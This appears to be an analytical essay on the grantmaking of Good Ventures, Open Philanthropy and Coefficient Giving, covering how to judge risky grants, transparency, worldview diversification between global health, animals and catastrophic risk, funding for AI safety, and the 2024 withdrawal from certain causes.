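A few results can prove little about whether a funder chose well. In an invented example, a funder makes ten risky grants of equal cost, each with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of producing nothing. A safe grant of the same cost always produces 5 units. Each risky grant is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units in expectation, twice as much as the safe one. But if the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten risky grants fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The funder would then have produced nothing despite choosing correctly every time, while ten safe grants would have produced 50 units.

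A second funder in this example also takes risks but has poor judgement. Its grants have only a 3% chance of success, so each is worth 3 units and the safe grant would have been better. The table gives each funder's chance of having no successes.

| Number of grants | Good judge (10% success rate) | Poor judge (3% success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% |

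Suppose an observer at first thinks a funder is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge. After ten straight failures, the observer should still see about a one-in-three chance that the funder is good, though fifty straight failures would be strong evidence of poor judgment. One success wouldn't settle the question either, because a poor judge has about a one-in-four chance of at least one success in ten tries.

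A large foundation makes fifty grants quickly, but it may wait decades for the results, particularly in science. The table also assumes that each grant succeeds or fails independently. If all fifty depend on the same mistaken belief about a field, they will fail together, and the record will contain much less information than fifty independent results would.

### From transparency to openness

Outsiders can examine the reasons for a grant before its results are known, if the funder publishes them. Tuna wanted to share Good Ventures' reasoning from the start. When she opened the foundation's blog in 2012, she wrote that its purpose was to describe what Good Ventures was "thinking, funding and learning" for the benefit of other donors. The foundation also published summaries of more than 20 conversations with charities, academics and others, according to its *Notes from Key Conversations*.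 Participants could edit the notes or keep them private, because Good Ventures didn't want to discourage frank talk.

In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky went further and promised that the project would publish a full list of the proposals it considered, the beliefs behind its choices, and the details of each deep investigation. He admitted that staff would rely on guesses and shortcuts, but said anyone should be able to read why they had made a decision and judge it "with as little need as possible to have trust in us".

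Three years later, when he wrote *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) understood why other foundations published so little. He explained that a careless page could damage GiveWell's reputation, and that a frank account of a disappointing grant could hurt the grantee. Staff sometimes negotiated the wording for months. He still thought the effort worthwhile, partly because writing for the public improved the staff's thinking. He doubted that any reader checked most of the claims, but readers could pick one that looked wrong and follow the footnotes. He said he would seriously consider dropping the emphasis on transparency if he came to believe that this would do more good.

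Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth account of most of its grants, as Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* records. Then Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that this would no longer be the default. He gave several reasons:

- The grants had become harder to explain. Two blog posts on the risks of AI had taken more than 70 hours of his own time and still gave only a broad outline.
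- General readers offered little useful criticism, and staff got most of it from specialists.
- In policy work, a detailed account could help a grantee's opponents anticipate its plans.
- Other staff now wrote the public accounts separately from the internal ones, which saved programme officers' time but made each public account an extra cost.

Karnofsky also began to prefer the word "openness" to "transparency", which he thought implied disclosing everything. Open Philanthropy would continue to publish a grants database, explanations of its causes, annual reviews and detailed accounts of selected grants. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about staff members' personal relationships with partner organisations.

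The argument about time is good, since a chief executive could spend 70 hours finding better grants instead. The argument about criticism is weaker. Karnofsky says general readers had little to offer because staff couldn't give them the full case, but publishing less won't make their criticism more useful. And when staff choose which grants to explain, the published accounts are a poor guide to the other grants, even if staff choose honestly.

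Coefficient Giving now publishes less about individual grants than Open Philanthropy did. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that each fund has a database with the "vast majority" of its grants, usually added within a few months. The databases leave out a few grants whose disclosure could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective. From 2012 to mid-2025, most grants also had a page briefly describing the grantee's work, but newer grants generally don't. The organisation still publishes long essays on its methods, such as its comparison of vaccine targets. Outsiders can therefore learn how staff think about a cause, but often not why they chose a particular grantee or what they expected from it.

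### Can a funder excuse any result?

A critic could make the serious objection that a funder with bad judgement could use the same defences for decades. The staff can count any success as a hit and say they expected most grants to fail. When outsiders find the reasoning thin, the staff can point to Karnofsky's prediction that the best grants would look that way. The experts who know better are often friends of the grantees.

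Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, made a version of this case in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* in April 2017. He compared Open Philanthropy's growth to a "confidence game", in which people use the trust they have already received as evidence that they deserve more. GiveWell measured its impact largely by how much money donors moved on its advice. It then used its reputation to enter fields where outsiders could check less, and Good Ventures' continued support looked like confirmation. As far as Hoffman could tell, nobody had gone back to test whether GiveWell's original predictions came true.

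Hoffman's best example is VillageReach, a charity that helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique. GiveWell once estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and directed over $2 million to it. GiveWell later came to doubt its conclusion about the pilot programme. But Hoffman found that GiveWell's impact page still counted the $2 million as a success, and that its public page on the charity barely reflected the doubts.

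Hoffman saw Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, as a further step. The grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. Hoffman argued that buying influence over an organisation meant claiming better judgement than the people running it, and that Open Philanthropy had no record of results to support such a claim. It also worried him that a leading OpenAI researcher was Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law, though he said this wasn't his central objection.

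Hoffman complained that GiveWell had stopped following malaria rates where the Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. As one reader replied under the EA Forum copy of *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, malaria rates can rise or fall for many reasons, which is why researchers test bed nets in randomised trials. Another commenter argued that GiveWell had earned its credibility by showing its decisions and letting readers judge them. Hoffman answered that making an audit easy isn't the same as carrying one out. He was right about that, and the commenter's defence applies less well to Coefficient Giving now that it publishes less about each grant.

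A commenter on Hoffman's own site offered a better defence. Good Ventures could question the staff directly, and could judge most grants after about two years. By then it would have spent perhaps a tenth of what it eventually meant to give, so it could still change course. Staff also write down forecasts, such as being 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year, an example from a 2022 post on the Good Ventures blog. If they make many forecasts like this, they can check whether about 70% come true. They get this feedback long before a grant could lead to a new vaccine or law, and it makes failures harder to excuse, but it doesn't show whether the milestones were worth reaching.

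Tuna's case for trusting the people closest to the work is also somewhat persuasive. Somerville and Youngs saw promise in a project that federal reviewers had turned down, and a committee that demanded a longer track record would probably have done the same. In 2016 Karnofsky defended such trust by large donors, who have time to question staff. He conceded that Open Philanthropy's public accounts would "not always provide sufficient reason to take us at our word".

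Hoffman's objection therefore applies less to Tuna relying on her own staff than to asking strangers to rely on them. That matters more now that Coefficient Giving invites other donors into its funds. Each year it could choose a random sample of old grants and publish what staff predicted and what happened. This would give donors better evidence for fairly little work, and the sample would include some of the stalled science grants as well as the successes.

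## How is money divided between global health, animals and catastrophic risks such as AI?

A funder can't tell whether caged hens or children dying of malaria are the more important problem just by counting them, because the answer also depends on how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's. Similarly, the importance of preventing a disaster that would end civilisation depends on whether to count the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and people disagree about that. Importance, neglectedness and tractability are useful only after a funder has taken a position on such questions.

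*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) compares the cost of helping people with the cost of helping hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen lives two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life, or one year for a cent. The comparison then depends on how much a year of hen life is worth relative to a year of human life.

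| Value of a hen's year, relative to a human's | Good done per dollar by hen campaigns, relative to bed nets |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 times as much |
| One-tenth | 1,000 times as much |
| One-hundredth | 100 times as much |
| One ten-thousandth | The same |
| Nothing | None |

The 25% is a rough guess, but unless it is wildly wrong, the choice of row matters more. Karnofsky thought the right value was unlikely to lie in the narrow range where the two do similar amounts of good, so one of them is probably far better. People who know the arguments disagree about which.

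### Why not back the best guess?

Open Philanthropy chose worldview diversification over giving everything to the likeliest or most valuable option. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morals or method, that favours one kind of giving. A funder that diversifies puts significant money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, though not necessarily equal amounts.

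His main argument is diminishing returns. He guessed that once a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk receives tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one unit of money does 5 units of good if given to the best and 1 if given to any of the others. Giving one unit to each produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best produces only 2 × 5 = 10.

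This works only if the best worldview is modestly better than the others. If it is *k* times as good, splitting the money produces *k* + 9 and concentrating it produces 2*k*, so concentrating it produces more whenever *k* is above nine. The gaps in most rows of the hen table are much larger. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument. But he regarded the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value", partly because he distrusted the calculations that suggested otherwise.

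A 2018 update from Open Philanthropy gives a good reason for that distrust. A funder might see a 10% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and a 90% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is then worth 0.1% of a human on average, and chickens are so cheap to help that they would still get most of the money. But if the funder measures in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and humans get the money. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and there is no agreed principle for choosing the unit. Karnofsky found the human unit more natural, but he didn't think a whole fortune should depend on that choice.

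Another argument for dividing the money is fairness. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, a shorter version of the essay, compares the donors to friends who have each bought a lottery ticket. Before the draw, the friends might agree that the winner will spend some of the money on what each of them wants. Working in several fields also has practical benefits. Staff gain expertise that they may need if they change their minds, and they can help donors with different views. They can also learn from some quick results, which work on rare catastrophes seldom provides.

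### From worldviews to budgets

The 2018 update describes three main worldviews. Under the "long-termist" one, a grant's value depends on how much it improves civilisation's long-term prospects. Under the other two, it depends on benefits over roughly the next 50 years, but they differ on whether animals count. Open Philanthropy would give each worldview a "bucket" of money and spend it by that worldview's standards.

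Karnofsky wanted each worldview's share of the money to depend partly on how plausible the worldview is and partly on how much would be at stake if it were true. He also imagined the worldviews as people who could make deals. For example, the long-termist might get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be higher than expected, and give some up if it turned out to be lower. Staff would write down the shares they preferred and discuss their differences, but Good Ventures' funders, Tuna and Moskovitz, would make the final decision.

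Karnofsky expected at least half of all available money to go to the long-term future, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. Farm animal welfare would keep a substantial budget, though he didn't know whether it would grow. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. He had no formula for the 10%, but less than 1% seemed clearly too small to him, and more than half seemed too large if other opportunities looked far better.

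Karnofsky reported that Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld strongly shared his intuition about straightforward charity. He thought they would be more nervous about deceiving themselves if all the money went to ambitious, speculative work. This is second-hand evidence of Tuna's view, and none of these essays carries her name. Good Ventures' short version uses "we" for the foundation but is unsigned. When Stanford PACS asked her in 2026 about balancing concentration and diversification, she talked about serving more donors and didn't use the term "worldview diversification". She and Moskovitz affirm the worth of both people and animals in their letter, but that doesn't determine how much money each should get.

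Spending has since moved towards global health. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* record $203.4 million from Good Ventures for development in 2024. If Coefficient Giving pays the full $1 billion it promised to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, about half of that year's giving will be left for catastrophic risks, animals and everything else. The 2018 shares applied to the whole fortune, so one year of giving isn't enough to conclude that the donors have abandoned them, but 10% is no longer a useful guide to what GiveWell's charities receive. One likely reason for the shift is that malaria programmes can use far more money than a small research field before returns fall sharply.

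### Are these the right worldviews?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2024), in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, likes the idea of splitting the money but thinks Open Philanthropy has drawn the categories badly. As he reads them, a donor who prefers bed nets to campaigns for hens must believe that animals don't count, and a donor who prefers bed nets to preventing catastrophes must care only about people alive now. Chappell thinks both beliefs are fairly clearly mistaken, so if he is right, funding global health needs a better justification.

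He proposes one for each cause. Animal welfare would represent "pure suffering reduction", global health "reliable global capacity growth", and work on catastrophic risks "high-impact long-shots". On this view, saving a child from malaria is especially valuable because the child can grow up to work and help others. Donors could then disagree mainly about facts, such as how far to trust speculative calculations and how much good healthy people go on to do. Care for the elderly would no longer belong under global health, because it relieves suffering without adding much capacity. It would have to compete with animal welfare for funding.

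Commenters replied that this would change global health more than Chappell suggests, because a funder trying to build capacity might choose people who are better placed to contribute than the very poor. Chappell answered that saving lives in poor countries is so much cheaper that it would probably still come first. Another commenter argued that most people who pay for bed nets think a child's life is worth saving whatever the child later contributes, and would put saving lives in a category of its own. Chappell sees no principled way to value a saved life beyond the welfare it brings to the person saved.

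The original categories also have a better defence than Chappell allows. In his update, Karnofsky gives two reasons for a human-centred worldview, neither of which requires believing that chickens feel nothing. A donor might distrust numerical weights for animals based mostly on guesswork, or might believe that people have special obligations to other people. The first reason is close to Chappell's own view that donors should give common sense some weight when theory leads to strange conclusions. Chappell is right that "near-termist" is a poor name for this attitude, because a donor can be cautious about speculation and still care about future generations.

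### How Tuna changed her mind about AI

Tuna took an interest in the long-term future early on. Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman argued in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (2013) that almost all the good a donor can do comes from influencing humanity's distant future. They suggested investigating five causes, including catastrophic risks, and thought some of the largest risks might come from advanced AI and biological weapons.

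In November 2013 Tuna commented that Shulman and Beckstead's approach sounded "a lot like what we're attempting to do" with GiveWell. She later added that GiveWell Labs was already investigating four of their five causes. Shulman suspected that he and Beckstead gave more weight to the long-term future than GiveWell did, but he wasn't sure about Good Ventures. Tuna replied that both organisations "care deeply about protecting the long-term trajectory of civilization".

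In 2026, Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy, "my heart was in our global health and development work". She spent her days on that work, and it felt tangible. She was glad that others were working on AI safety but didn't fully share their sense of urgency. People can believe that a danger is important without feeling alarmed by it, and Tuna funded AI safety work for years, starting in 2015, before she felt strongly about it. She would probably have waited if she had chosen causes by following her passions.

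Tuna says she changed her mind because evidence of AI progress accumulated and she trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument. Karnofsky had made a similar shift much earlier, and explained it in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*. Tuna says her concern for global health hasn't diminished, particularly now that major institutions have withdrawn from it.

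Tuna was persuaded by fast progress in AI and by her colleagues' views, which support different conclusions. Fast progress is good evidence that powerful AI could arrive soon, and the past two years have strengthened that evidence. It is weaker evidence that such systems will be dangerous, and it is little help in judging whether grants can make them safer. Tuna relied more on her colleagues for those two questions. They know the subject far better than she does, but people who choose to work on AI risk usually believe in it already, so their agreement is less informative than it looks.

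### What the AI money is for

Tuna expects AI to bring enormous benefits and argues that the market will pay for them. Companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, but no comparable reasons to make sure people use it safely. She wants philanthropy to help make up for this.

She lists three aims for Coefficient Giving's AI safety work:

- Making it clearer what the most advanced systems can do, for example by testing whether they could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. This includes support for journalism about where AI is heading.
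- Developing safeguards against the worst risks. Some grantees look for ways to detect misaligned behaviour, where a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and others work on policy at think tanks.
- Training and supporting people to work on AI safety and governance in government, universities and civil society.

Her argument is strongest for catastrophes. Customers and courts can punish a company whose product does ordinary harm, which gives it some reason to be careful. But no company could compensate the world for a catastrophe, so companies have too little financial reason to prevent one. This may also explain why Tuna leaves problems such as biased algorithms and job losses to other funders. Unlike a catastrophe that hasn't happened, these problems already have visible victims who can campaign and sue.

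The best-known AI grant, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, doesn't fit this case well. OpenAI has since become one of the leading commercial developers and has the incentives that worry Tuna. Open Philanthropy took a board seat, betting that it could influence a developer from the inside. Her current aims depend much less on a developer's goodwill, since outsiders can test systems, study safeguards and train officials whatever the company wants.

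AI accounts for a minority of Open Philanthropy's giving, though it gets a great deal of attention. In late 2024 a member of the organisation's AI policy team wrote that it had given far more to global health and development.

### Causes the donors won't fund

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several "sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it left made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation said it had grown too fast and was "stretched too thin", because each new field took up its leaders' time and energy, and it wanted to concentrate on strategies they "feel more bought in" on. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision, and acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

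Good Ventures didn't name the sub-causes, but grantees and forum readers identified work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects. The overall budget for farm animal welfare didn't change. Berger (2024), who shared the announcement on the EA Forum, gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern as another example of work the foundation wouldn't fund.

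Moskovitz defended the decision in the comments. He said he spent some energy on almost every cause, and found this harder when he lacked conviction. Insect welfare cost little money, but he wasn't convinced that it was a better use of resources than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He wanted somebody who felt strongly about it to take over. He also felt responsible for what his grantees did. "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much," he wrote. He no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave such choices to its staff.

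This is hard to reconcile with Tuna's account of the method. In 2026 she said she had changed her mind most about how important it is to let the people with the deepest understanding set the direction, even when it felt less intuitive to her. In 2024 the foundation she shares with Moskovitz overruled such people, partly because its leaders didn't feel committed enough. Funding what one feels committed to is also fairly close to following the advice about passions that she and Moskovitz had found unhelpful.

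Still, Moskovitz had a point about attention. If every cause takes some of the donors' time, a sensible funder should take that into account. But a tiny field may need as many hours of a donor's thought as a large one, so counting time puts the smallest fields at the greatest disadvantage. Those are often the most neglected, and so the ones the method is supposed to find. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) says that the organization chose all its areas through the same process. That may be true of the research, but a cause also needs a donor who is willing to fund it.

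Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer get grants, thought "blacklist" was a better description than a narrowing of priorities. He said the new rules excluded particular methods, associations and conclusions, even among people working on AI safety. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, so he had needed to make the exclusions broad.

Berger responded by looking for more donors. He apologised to the grantees and called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks. He invited other philanthropists to fund what Good Ventures had declined to, and said the change had led Open Philanthropy to invest sooner in advising them. Moskovitz also wanted more donors. He said his power over the organisation came from the lack of other funders rather than from formal control, and offered to leave its board.

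New donors filled only some of the gaps. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to support insect welfare research at the think tank Rethink Priorities through 2026, but the think tank's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding.

Politics also limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. Good Ventures had told it that Good Ventures wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. A member of the AI policy team said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that many of the foundation's grantees worked with Republicans. The team recommended conservative projects to other donors, and had found it easier to find money than promising projects. Habryka doubted that projects were the scarcer of the two, arguing that good people wouldn't start them if they expected the largest funder to turn them away. The disagreement is hard to settle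 because nobody can count the groups that never formed. But a funder worried about AI has good reason to want allies in both parties, since either may be in power when important decisions are made.

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects, case by case. The update didn't mention insects or wild animals. Some grantees had lost and regained access to the largest funder in their field within sixteen months, though nobody had announced any new finding about how important, neglected or tractable their work was.
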